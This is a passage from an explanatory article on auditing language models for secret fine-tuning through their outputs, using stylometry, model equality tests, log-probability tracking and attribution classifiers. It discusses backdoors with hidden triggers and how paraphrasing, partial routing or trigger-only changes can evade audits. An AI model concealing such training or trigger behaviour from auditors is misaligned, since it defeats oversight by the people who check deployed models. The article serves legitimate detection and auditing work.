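# Can the style of a model's outputs reveal what it was secretly fine-tuned on?

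## Fine-tuning, writing style and what an auditor can observe

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Many organisations that offer one took an existing model and fine-tuned it, which means they trained it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, for example to teach it more medicine or make it sound friendlier. Users often have no way of knowing what was in that data. It may have consisted of outputs from another company's model. It may have given the model a hidden disposition, such as a tendency to flatter users or favour one country, or a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An auditor who suspects any of this may have only the model's replies to examine, so it matters whether the style of those replies reveals how the model was trained.

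An auditor would naturally compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, which here means the model just before the fine-tuning in question, even if it was already a finished chat model.

### From logits to words

Models read and write tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rare one. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

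p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Software picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If fine-tuning raises the logit of "however" by 0.2 and leaves "but" unchanged, the odds of "however" against "but" are multiplied by exp(0.2), an increase of about 22%. Nobody would notice that in one reply, but it would show up in a count over ten thousand replies. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, points out that later tokens depend heavily on the first one, so a small change in the opening word's probability can also redirect a whole reply.

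Fine-tuning changes logits by changing weights, the billions of stored numbers the model computes with. For each training example, the procedure computes which way to move each weight to make the example's next token more probable, then moves it slightly in that direction. Nearly all the weights change. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compared several further-trained variants of Qwen3-14B, which has about 14 billion weights, and found that roughly 98% of the weights had changed in every variant.

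A cheaper method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix W₀ with k rows and d columns, the fine-tuned model uses

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

where B has k rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The number r, the rank, is small. With k and d both 4,096 and a rank of 16, the original matrix holds 16.8 million numbers and the add-on 131,072, which is under 1%. On GPT-3, according to *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, it can cut the count of trainable numbers by a factor of 10,000. B usually starts at zero, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains, so training begins from exactly the base model's behaviour, and afterwards the trainer can add the product into W₀. Once that has happened there is no separate add-on left to find.

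### Why training on one subject alters replies on another

It may seem odd that lessons in algebra should affect how a model describes a holiday. But the model has no sealed compartment for algebra, and both subjects run through the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others. For one small training step on a prompt x with the desired reply y, the effect on some other prompt x′ is approximately

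Δ log π(y | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

The left side is the change in the log-probability of y as a reply to x′. On the right, η is the step size, and G, the gradient of the training error, measures how far the model's current logits for x are from producing y. The matrix A (unrelated to the A in LoRA) converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. K matters most here. It measures how far the same weights control the logits for both prompts. If K were zero, training on x would not change the log-probabilities of replies to x′. K is unlikely to be zero for two prompts in the same language, because they share a grammar and many common words.

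The size of the spillover, and what determines it, are less certain. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) hypothesises that training prompts and unrelated test prompts overlap in the model's internal representations before fine-tuning, and that behaviour spreads in proportion to the overlap. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) gives a hint about the direction of the shift. In the last third of a small Qwen model's layers, updates tended to push logits towards tokens that were frequent in the training data, with average correlations of 0.25 for ordinary fine-tuning data, 0.19 for code and 0.09 for encyclopaedia text. These correlations are weak, and the paper treats them only as a pattern.

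Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers without needing examples to copy, seems to be similarly conservative. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that it mostly re-ranks tokens that were already plausible under the base model and seldom promotes unlikely ones. So an auditor should expect changes in how often the model uses its usual words more often than unusual new words.

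Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested the spillover directly in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*. They trained LoRA add-ons for two models, each on 1,200 mathematics examples, then collected replies to 799 general, open-ended prompts. Using the word and letter sequences in a single reply, a simple classifier correctly identified whether it came from the fine-tuned or base model about 60% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 70% for Qwen3-8B, where guessing gives 50%. These averages include versions with the add-on turned down to a twentieth of its strength, and accuracy improved as the strength increased.

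An auditor who can classify a single reply with only 60% accuracy can collect more replies. If the errors on different replies were independent, a majority vote over 100 replies would be right about 97% of the time.

### Stylometry

Stylometry identifies authors by measurable habits of writing, such as how often they use the same words. Its most famous case concerns the *Federalist* papers, essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New York to ratify the new American constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had claims to the same twelve essays. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) set out to determine who wrote them by counting words.

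Average sentence length could not distinguish Hamilton from Madison, because Hamilton's sentences averaged 34.55 words and Madison's 34.59. Words closely tied to a topic were unreliable, because "war" is common in an essay about armies whoever wrote it. Function words, which are grammatical words such as "by", "to" and "of", worked because their rates hardly depend on the topic. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison about once in six thousand. For each of 30 words, Mosteller and Wallace computed how many times more likely its count in a disputed paper was under Madison's habits than under Hamilton's, then multiplied these ratios together. The results favored Madison for all twelve papers. The weakest result was for No. 55, with odds of 80 to 1 after they had corrected for the method's known exaggerations. They were surprised that the dullest high-frequency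 words distinguished the two writers best.

Two features of this case carry over to language models. First, a light edit can shift the odds considerably. The newspaper text of No. 58 contains one "upon" that is missing from the book edition Mosteller and Wallace mainly used, and restoring it cuts the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, though they remain enormous. Second, the calculation assumes that one of two candidates wrote each paper alone. *The Twelve Disputed 'Federalist' Papers* argues instead that many of the twelve, perhaps all, were collaborations. A model trained on the outputs of several others would raise the same difficulty.

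In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a simpler measure, now known as Burrows's Delta. Take the n most common words in a collection of texts. For each word i, compute its relative frequency p_i in a text, subtract the word's mean frequency μ_i across the collection, and divide by the standard deviation σ_i, the typical spread around that mean. The result is a z-score. Delta is the mean absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts:

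z_i = (p_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Δ(T₁, T₂) = (1/n) · Σ_i | z_i(T₁) − z_i(T₂) |

Here is the calculation for two models and three words. All the numbers are invented, and rates are per thousand words.

| Word | Mean rate | Standard deviation | Model A | Model B | z for A | z for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 55 | 5 | 58 | 53 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 1.0 |
| and | 30 | 4 | 28 | 34 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
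| but | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

Delta is (1.0 + 1.5 + 2.0) / 3 = 1.5. The word "but" has the smallest raw gap, one occurrence per thousand words, but contributes the most because its rate barely varies in the collection. Burrows intended this effect. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* explains that the z-scores give all 150 words in his set equal weight despite their very different frequencies. *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) adds that subtracting one z-score from another cancels the means, leaving only the gap in rates divided by σ_i. An auditor can therefore see each word's share of the distance.

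To interpret a Delta of 1.5, the auditor first needs to measure the Delta between two batches of text from the same model, which also differ a little by chance. A Delta of 1.5 is large if two batches from A differ by 0.3, but it is noise if they differ by 1.4.

Fine-tuning can also reduce the stylistic distance between a model's output and the writing of the training data's author, sometimes to almost nothing. In *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Trigram–Cosine Stylometric Delta*, Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya (2025) used LoRA to train a 7-billion-weight Mistral model on the diaries of the Russian writer Mikhail Prishvin. Although some of the output was nonsense, the classic Delta measure could not distinguish it from Prishvin's own entries. Counting three-word sequences and comparing texts by the angle between their z-scores worked better. Across all the human and machine diaries in the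 study, agreement with the true grouping rose from 0.53 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random grouping scores about 0. The study had only eleven collections of text to group, so this improvement is only suggestive.

### Four kinds of feature

Function words are only one thing to count. Modarres and colleagues use four groups of features, and the division is a handy one.

An auditor can start with layout and length, which include the number of words, paragraphs, headings, bullet points and commas, and how often phrases repeat. These features are easy to measure but also easy to remove, since a request for plain paragraphs eliminates half of them. Stylometrists work mainly with grammar and function words, including sequences of parts of speech such as an adjective followed by a noun. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024)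 found that fine-tuning Llama-2 models for chat visibly changed their part-of-speech frequencies, even though the architecture stayed the same. They use "fingerprint" to mean a statistical pattern like this that distinguishes a model's outputs.

Vocabulary covers words, word pairs and runs of three to five letters, weighted so that items found in nearly every reply count for little. For meaning, a separate model converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar subjects. In the tests by Modarres and colleagues, embeddings identified models less accurately once formatting and punctuation were removed, so embeddings evidently carry some style as well as meaning.

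Which words to examine depends on what the auditor wants to know. Mosteller and Wallace excluded "war" because its frequency varied with the topic. An auditor trying to discover the subject of a model's training data wants such words, provided the prompt did not invite them. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, therefore used 200 prompts free of specialist vocabulary, such as "Describe your morning routine." If the answers to that prompt keep mentioning blood pressure, the prompt's wording is not the reason.

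### Levels of access

With text-only access, the auditor can only send prompts and read replies. Some services also return token probabilities, which let the auditor detect small changes with far fewer queries. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of some opening word from 0.001 to 0.003. An auditor with only text would need thousands of replies to notice, since 5,000 replies would open with the word about 5 times before fine-tuning and 15 times after. If the service reports the probability, one query shows the change. The auditor can also use the probabilities to calculate the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p log p, which is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

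An auditor with white-box access has the model's weights, so they can run the model privately and read its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Terms vary between papers. Rane reserves "white-box" for access to the add-on's weights, calls access to activations "gray-box", and includes token probabilities in "black-box" access, with text-only access as a stricter variant. The success rate of a "black-box" method may therefore depend on token probabilities, which a text-only auditor can't see.

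An auditor who has the base model can give it and the fine-tuned model the same prompts, and any systematic difference between their replies needs explaining. Researchers call this comparison model diffing. Without the base model, the auditor must use old saved replies or other models for comparison, and can't be sure whether an unusual habit predates the fine-tuning.

### The questions an audit asks

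In order, they are:

1. Has anyone changed the model?
2. Which other model's writing does its output resemble?
3. What subject did the new training data cover?
4. Does the model have a disposition that its trainer concealed?
5. Does some trigger alter its behaviour?

The first requires only a difference of any kind. The second and third require a classifier trained on reference texts from candidate models or known subjects. For the fourth, there may be no list of candidates. The fifth is harder still, because a model with a backdoor can behave normally on every prompt that lacks the trigger.

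Methods for the last two are hard to test on real products because nobody outside the company knows the right answer. Researchers therefore test them on model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known hidden property. But a property planted for an experiment may be easier to find than one that a careful trainer wanted to hide.

### Measuring success

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing chance accuracy, the score expected from blind guessing. If the options are equally common, chance accuracy is 50% for two options, 20% for five and 12.5% for eight. A small study can also beat chance by luck. Rane's classifier, which used statistics of the add-on's weights, identified the correct subject out of five for 42% of 36 fine-tuned models. But the models came in pairs trained on the same data. After Rane accounted for this, the 95% confidence interval was 19% to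 64%, which includes the 20% expected from guessing.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. If 10 of 1,000 models have hidden training, a test that catches 9 of them with a false positive rate of 5% will also flag about 50 innocent models, so about 85% of the models it flags will be innocent. Detectors of AI-written prose can have a much lower rate. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one of 9,687 human documents as AI-written. At that rate, the test in the example would most likely flag no innocent models.

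Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. AUROC measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three altered models score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three unaltered ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the altered model scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairings, and the AUROC is 0.89. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, including ones too lenient for an auditor to use. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 may still catch few altered models when the threshold is strict enough to make false accusations rare.

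## Testing whether a served model has been changed

An auditor begins by collecting replies from the served model and from a reference, which must predate the suspected training. The reference may be a copy of the published weights, the developer's own service, or replies the auditor saved earlier.

A two-sample test compares the two sets of replies. Its null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same probability distribution. The test produces a p-value, the chance of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true.

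One question can be enough. Suppose the auditor asks each model 100 times for a random number between 1 and 100, and the reference answers "42" 60 times while the served model does so 40 times. If nothing has changed, the best estimate of the shared rate is 100 out of 200, or 0.5. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 0.071

The observed difference is 0.20, so z = 0.20 / 0.071 ≈ 2.8. Two samples from an unchanged model would differ by at least this much about 0.5% of the time.

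That figure holds only if the auditor chose the question in advance. With 40 questions, the chance that at least one shows such a gap by luck is about 17%. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore combine the p-values from several questions into one, using a formula that gives the smallest the most weight. Their test asks a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours. With five questions and 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, it detected most cases in which they had swapped one model for another.

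### Model Equality Testing

Users mostly want paragraphs, not single numbers, and two long replies are almost never identical, so simple counting fails. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for this case. Call the reference's distribution of replies P and the served model's Q. The null hypothesis is that P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every reply y to every prompt x in a chosen set. To measure the departure from it, they use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

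MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two replies from the reference model, z and z′ are two from the served model, E is an average, and k measures how similar two replies to the same prompt are. If the models are the same, two replies are equally similar on average whether they come from one model or both, so the three terms cancel. Gao and colleagues got the best results with a simple k that counts the positions at which both replies have the same token.

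We can calculate the MMD for the "42" example if we assume every other answer was "37" and treat the observed rates as exact. Two reference replies match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and so do two replies from the served model. A reference reply and a served reply match with probability 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48. The MMD is therefore 0.52 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.08.

As with Burrows's Delta, the auditor needs to know how large the MMD gets by chance. A permutation test estimates this by pooling all the replies, then repeatedly shuffling them, splitting them into two new groups and recomputing the MMD. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the original, the p-value is 0.012.

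Comparing replies position by position can miss differences in how words are combined. If one model writes "red apple" or "green pear" equally often, and another writes "red pear" or "green apple" equally often, they never give the same reply. But each word is equally common at each position in both models, so the MMD is zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but found that the comparison still detected the changes they cared about.

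They tested the method on models that they had altered themselves. They had quantized some, storing the weights with fewer bits to reduce the cost of running the model, and added a watermark, a statistical signal hidden in the choice of words, to others. With 25 prompts and about 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real change) of 77.4%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on computer code and tested it on continuations of Wikipedia passages. After only 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time. Training on one subject had again changed the model's outputs on another, so an auditor can notice that some training took place without guessing its subject.

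"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" audited 31 commercial endpoints (addresses to which a program sends prompts) that served four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, including all of Perplexity's. For Llama-3 8B, the distance between Perplexity's version and Meta's weights was 0.03, the same as the distance between that model and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. No audit cost more than a dollar. Nobody outside the companies learned why the eleven endpoints differed.

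### One word, or one list of numbers

Gao and colleagues used replies of 50 tokens or more, whereas *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used one-word replies. Bruckner gave 165 models ten small tasks, such as naming a random number, a favourite colour or a city, in each of four languages. Language models are bad at choosing randomly. When asked 30 times for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47.

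To compare two models on one prompt, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p_i and q_i are the rates at which the models give answer i, and m_i is the average of the two rates, then

JSD(p, q) = ½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Two batches from the same model (usually 15 answers each) had a median divergence of 0.075 on a prompt, compared with 0.489 for batches from different models. The divergence in the "42" example is only 0.03, which would be too small to distinguish from noise with 15 answers.

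The divergence, averaged over all 40 prompts, also helps identify a model's ancestry. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. For checking a claimed identity, he reports an equal error rate of 7.3% with about 600 queries, which means the threshold can be set so that the test rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts 7.3% of false ones. The rate rises to 9.5% with 240 queries and 10.6% with 120.

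These rates overstate how well the method would detect secret fine-tuning, because the false claims in the experiment involved entirely different models. A lightly fine-tuned copy should be much closer to the original. After heavy training, though, one Nvidia model built from Llama 3.3 ended up closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model.

*One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gets more information from a single request by asking for 294 integers between 1 and 355 in one reply. A classifier then identifies the model from how often each number appears and the order of the numbers. It picked the right model out of 51 in 92.72% of cases from one reply, and in 97.12% from four. However, the classifier must always name one of those 51 models. Given a secretly fine-tuned GPT-6 Astra, it might well answer "GPT-6 Astra", and the auditor would learn nothing about the training.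 To test for a change, the auditor would have to collect many lists from both the reference and the served model and compare them.

### Tracking token probabilities

If the service returns token probabilities, the auditor can detect far smaller changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply. The service returns log-probabilities for the few most likely candidates for that token. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, partly because the hardware processes each request alongside other users' requests. The method therefore averages each candidate's log-probability over several requests at each of the two times being compared. It then calculates the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages and uses a permutation test to check whether that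 difference is significant.

On a collection of slightly altered models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for Model Equality Testing. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 instead of $146. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was much harder to detect because, after 256 steps on a small Qwen model, it had changed the weights about 250 times less in total than ordinary fine-tuning. But the experiment used a very low learning rate, and a commercial LoRA job would probably change the weights more.

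The researchers monitored 189 live endpoints for four months and found 37 suspected changes. They wrote to four of the providers. Two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, present a way to detect changes to a model using only its text output. Most providers don't offer more than text. Only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities. The method sets the model to choose its most probable token every time and searches for prompts on which the top two tokens are almost exactly tied. On such a prompt, tiny numerical noise determines which token is chosen, so the answer varies between requests. Even a slight change to the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. Using five such prompts with three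 requests each, the method detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUROC of 0.87. Over 23 days, it flagged 8 of 53 live endpoints. One was flagged because Together AI had started redirecting requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one, according to its public changelog.

### What a positive result leaves open

That redirection was an announced update. A positive result shows that two samples probably came from different distributions, and fine-tuning is only one possible reason. The provider may have quantized the model, changed the system prompt (the standing instructions an operator places before the user's message), altered the sampling settings, or made a mistake. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. Miao and colleagues found that changing the configuration alone could make their test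 reject a model whose weights were unchanged, and they concede that the test cannot identify the cause.

A model's outputs can change even when it is only moved to another company's servers. When Bruckner compared the same model at two providers, the median distance was 0.227, between the 0.140 typical of two batches from one deployment and the 0.463 typical of different models. In 10 of 34 such pairs, the distance was within the range he normally saw between different models.

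Some causes leave a recognisable pattern. The software divides every logit by the temperature, the most common sampling setting, before applying softmax. Gao and colleagues detected a change in temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 almost every time, so an auditor who ignores temperature will get false alarms. But changing the temperature never changes how the answers rank by probability. In the earlier example, the model output "42" in 60 of 100 trials. If its other 40 answers were all "37", a higher temperature would push the share of "42" towards 50% but never down to 40%, so the auditor could largely rule temperature out. If those 40 answers were spread evenly over 40 numbers, raising the temperature from 1 to about 1.25 would explain the whole drop to 40%.

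Quantization has no such clear signature, and its effect varies by model. The 8-bit version of Llama-3.1 8B passed Gao and colleagues' test about as often as the original, while the 8-bit version of Llama-3 70B failed every time.

Detection also depends on the prompt. The IRIS test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could detect a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model on a prompt with many plausible answers, but could barely detect it on a prompt with one likely answer.

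If the reference model's weights are published, an auditor can test whether something other than fine-tuning explains a difference in outputs. The auditor runs the reference model in 8-bit and 4-bit form, at several temperatures and with plausible system prompts, and compares the served model with each version. If one matches, fine-tuning isn't needed to explain the difference. Gao and colleagues did a small version of this, flagging an endpoint only if it differed from Meta's weights at both accepted precisions.

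In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) built 237 configurations of 25 models, varying the temperature, system prompt and quantization and including a few models whose weights had been edited to remove refusals. They asked each configuration for random sequences of two symbols. From 32 replies, their classifier identified the exact configuration 77% of the time. It seldom got the temperature wrong, and most of its errors involved system prompts and quantization. However, a secretly fine-tuned model is a configuration that the auditor has never seen. When the researchers held some configurations back, the method flagged only 41% of the unfamiliar samples, and 23% of its flags were correct.

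The size of the change helps a little in identifying its cause. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how much probability moves between tokens when a deployment changes. For a Llama 3 model, more than a tenth of the probability moved in 0.017% of cases when the model ran normally, 1.7% under 8-bit quantization and 11% when another model replaced it. Quantization is therefore an unlikely explanation for a very large shift, but a small shift could come from either quantization or fine-tuning, since light fine-tuning can change a model less than quantization does.

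An auditor can also choose a less sensitive test. *KBF* (2026) compares only the model's most probable answers. Quantization and hardware changes alter these far less often than they alter randomly sampled answers. A sensible auditor would use near-ties to detect a change, and steadier answers to judge whether more than the hardware changed.

For a closed model, the auditor has to use the developer's own service as a reference, fix every setting the interface allows, and check changelogs. A hidden system prompt is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because nobody can list all the possible prompts. The content of the replies may then be better evidence than the size of the shift, since quantization, for example, has no particular tendency to make a model start mentioning blood pressure.

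### Changes that appear only occasionally

A negative result is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a provider sends a fraction π of requests to an altered model and the rest to the original. Miao and colleagues write the resulting distribution as

P_served = (1 − π) · P_reference + π · P_altered

If 5% of replies come from the altered model (π = 5%), and it outputs "42" 40% of the time instead of 60%, the overall rate falls only from 60% to 59%. A test on 100 replies will almost never detect that drop, though a test on a large enough sample would.

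Collecting more replies doesn't help if the change appears only on certain prompts and the auditor never sends one. For example, a model might behave differently only when asked about a particular company. On 25 Wikipedia passages that never mention the company, its replies may have exactly the same distribution as before. In that case the null hypothesis, which covers only the tested prompts, is true, and the model should pass. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to resellers of well-known models, warns for this reason against treating a pass as a certificate.

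A backdoor added as a rule in the routing software can leave replies to prompts without the trigger unchanged. Fine-tuning the backdoor into the weights usually changes the model's outputs on unrelated prompts slightly, so log-probabilities or near-ties may reveal that someone trained the model, but not what the trigger is.

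## Telling closely related models apart by their writing

Once an auditor knows that a served model differs from its reference, the next step is to find out which model's writing it resembles, which researchers call attribution. Unrelated models are easy to tell apart from a page of text, but a secretly fine-tuned model shares nearly all its training with its base model. The auditor therefore needs to know how similar two models can be before a classifier can no longer separate their replies.

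### Building an attribution classifier

The auditor lists the candidate models and sends them all the same prompts. If the prompts differed, a classifier could succeed just by learning that one model's replies happened to be about cooking. A program then turns each reply into numbers, such as word frequencies, and the classifier learns from replies whose source is known. A simple and common choice is logistic regression, which computes a score for each candidate k:

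score_k = b_k + Σ_j w_kj · x_j

Here x_j is the value of feature j in the reply, and the classifier learns the weights w_kj and the constants b_k from the training replies. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as it does with a language model's logits. If one candidate uses "certainly" more than the others, the word gets a positive weight for that candidate, and the classifier becomes more likely to assign replies containing it to that candidate.

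The auditor has to test the classifier on replies it hasn't seen. Modarres and colleagues divided their 799 prompts into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every group. They kept everything connected with one prompt in the same group. Otherwise the classifier could train on a paraphrase of a reply, be tested on the original, and get the answer right by recognising the content.

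The classifier always picks a name from its list, even if the true source isn't there. The closed-set assumption, that the true source is on the list, holds in most published experiments, but an auditor can seldom rely on it.

### Word choice carries most of the signal

McGovern and colleagues showed in 2024 that a fairly simple classifier can identify the source of a text. They counted short sequences of words, letters and parts of speech, and trained a standard classifier that combines many small decision trees on those counts. On essays by humans, ChatGPT and Claude, it reached an average F1 of 0.91, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a source's texts that the classifier finds with the share of its attributions to that source that are right. Models from the same family often wrote similarly. For example, the part-of-speech frequencies of the LLaMA models hardly changed with size.

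Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned a neural network on 10,000 replies from each of five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It identified the source of a new reply 97.1% of the time, against 20% by chance. To find out what the classifier relied on, they altered the text. Accuracy was still 88.9% with punctuation removed and the words in random order, but fell to 39.1% when they shuffled the letters instead. When they replaced every word with a placeholder, leaving only the headings, lists and bold type, accuracy was 73.1%. The first token of a reply alone gave about 50%, as ChatGPT often opened with "certainly" and Claude with "based on".

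Sun and colleagues had another model paraphrase the replies or translate them into Chinese, and classifiers trained on the rewritten text still identified the source model with more than 91% accuracy. Training on summaries instead reduced accuracy to 58.1%. So the models also differed in the content of their replies, which paraphrasing preserves.

### How much survives rewriting

Modarres and colleagues tested this more systematically, with newer models and far less training data. They collected one reply per prompt from each of eight models, all from different families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. They trained a logistic regression classifier to tell the models apart, where random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows its accuracy with all features together and with two of the four feature groups.

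| Version of the reply | All features | Layout and length | Words and letter sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 52.4% | 80.1% |
| First and last words cut | 76.1% | 48.8% | 76.3% |
| Formatting also removed | 71.9% | 41.9% | 72.5% |
| Capitals, punctuation and symbols also removed | 67.0% | 25.6% | 67.8% |
| Original, fully paraphrased | 71.9% | 48.1% | 68.2% |
| Fully paraphrased, then capitals, punctuation and all other surface cues removed | 55.9% | 23.1% | 53.9% |

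Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and paraphrasing plus the removal of surface cues lowered it by 25.5. The paraphrasing model, GPT-4o mini, was told to keep the length, tone and broad organisation of each reply, which is why accuracy from layout features fell so little in the fifth row. A trainer who wanted to hide the source would give different instructions. However, Sun and colleagues saw a drop of only about six points from paraphrasing, using a stronger classifier and roughly fifteen times as many training replies per model. Some of the drop in the table may therefore come from a weak classifier rather than missing information.

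Short texts are much harder to tell apart. In a test on replies of at least 400 words, after the most severe treatment, accuracy was about 50% with the full reply, about 27% with 50 words from the end, and about 22% with 50 words from the start or middle. The advantage of endings is a little odd because the opening word reveals so much in untouched text, but the treatment had already removed the first and last words.

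The task affects accuracy even more. When the classifier had trained on other sets of prompts, it identified the model behind 95.3% of replies that argued a case or gave advice and 87.8% of creative ones, but only 35.9% of rewrites of a supplied passage and 39.4% of replies that combined several source notes. The last two tasks dictate most of the content, so the model has fewer choices to make. Accuracy also varied widely between models. The classifier recognised Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75% of its rewrites, but GPT-4.1 in only 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. An auditor can usually compensate for a weak classifier by collecting more replies, but that fails if the classifier's most common answer is the wrong model, so it is better to start with open-ended questions.

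Switching languages between training and testing is another obstacle. A classifier trained and tested on Persian replies reached 86.4% accuracy, and one trained and tested on Chinese replies reached 83.6%, so the method isn't limited to English. But when Modarres and colleagues trained in one of the three languages and tested in another, average accuracy fell to 33.4%. Training on Persian and testing on English gave 19.7%. They had to leave out vocabulary, which can't transfer between languages, and their grammatical features came from a program built for English. An auditor testing a model's Persian replies should therefore collect reference texts in Persian.

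Modarres and colleagues improved accuracy throughout by averaging the embeddings of all eight models' replies to each prompt and subtracting that average from each reply's embedding. This removes what the replies share because they answer the same question. Accuracy rose to 53.0% in the cross-language tests and to 48.8% on English rewriting tasks. They treat the adjustment as a diagnostic because someone who finds a text outside an experiment won't have the other models' answers to the same prompt. An auditor who chooses the prompts can get those answers, so this limitation matters less in an audit.

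### Siblings, new versions and students

The same method is much less accurate within a model family. It could tell apart single replies from the 8-billion and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3.1 with only 61.4% accuracy, where guessing between the two would give 50%. Accuracy was 72.1% for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 4 Maverick, and 66.7% for DeepSeek-V4 Flash and its later update. But it reached 94.4% for two successive versions of Mistral Small, so a shared name and a similar size don't guarantee a similar style. In Sun and colleagues' tests, chat training changed Qwen2.5's writing much more than a tenfold increase in size did. Their classifier identified the size of a chat model with 59.8% accuracy (four sizes, so 25% by chance), but it distinguished the 7-billion-weight chat model from the version without chat training with 96.8% accuracy.

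Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's outputs, might be expected to erase the difference between the two. Modarres and colleagues tested three pairs:

| Teacher | Student | Original replies | Paraphrased, surface cues removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron 4B | 74.6% | 65.6% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | Minitron 8B | 99.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 2B | 77.9% | 62.8% |

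All three students were at least as easy to tell apart from their teachers as most sibling models were from each other, so an auditor can't clear a model of copying just because its replies differ from the suspected teacher's. To prove that it did copy, the auditor would need to compare how closely it resembles that teacher with how closely it resembles other models.

### Turning a fine-tune up and down

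The pairs above differ in many ways at once. To isolate fine-tuning, Modarres and colleagues varied only the strength of the LoRA add-ons that they had trained on mathematics problems. There were four, one for each combination of base model (Llama or Qwen) and problem collection. They multiplied each finished add-on ΔW by a strength s before adding it to the original weights:

W(s) = W₀ + s · ΔW

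At strength s = 0 the model is the base model, and at s = 1 it is the fully fine-tuned one. They set s to 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and had each version answer the 799 general prompts. For each version with s above zero, they trained one classifier to tell its replies from the base model's and another to tell them from the next weaker version's.

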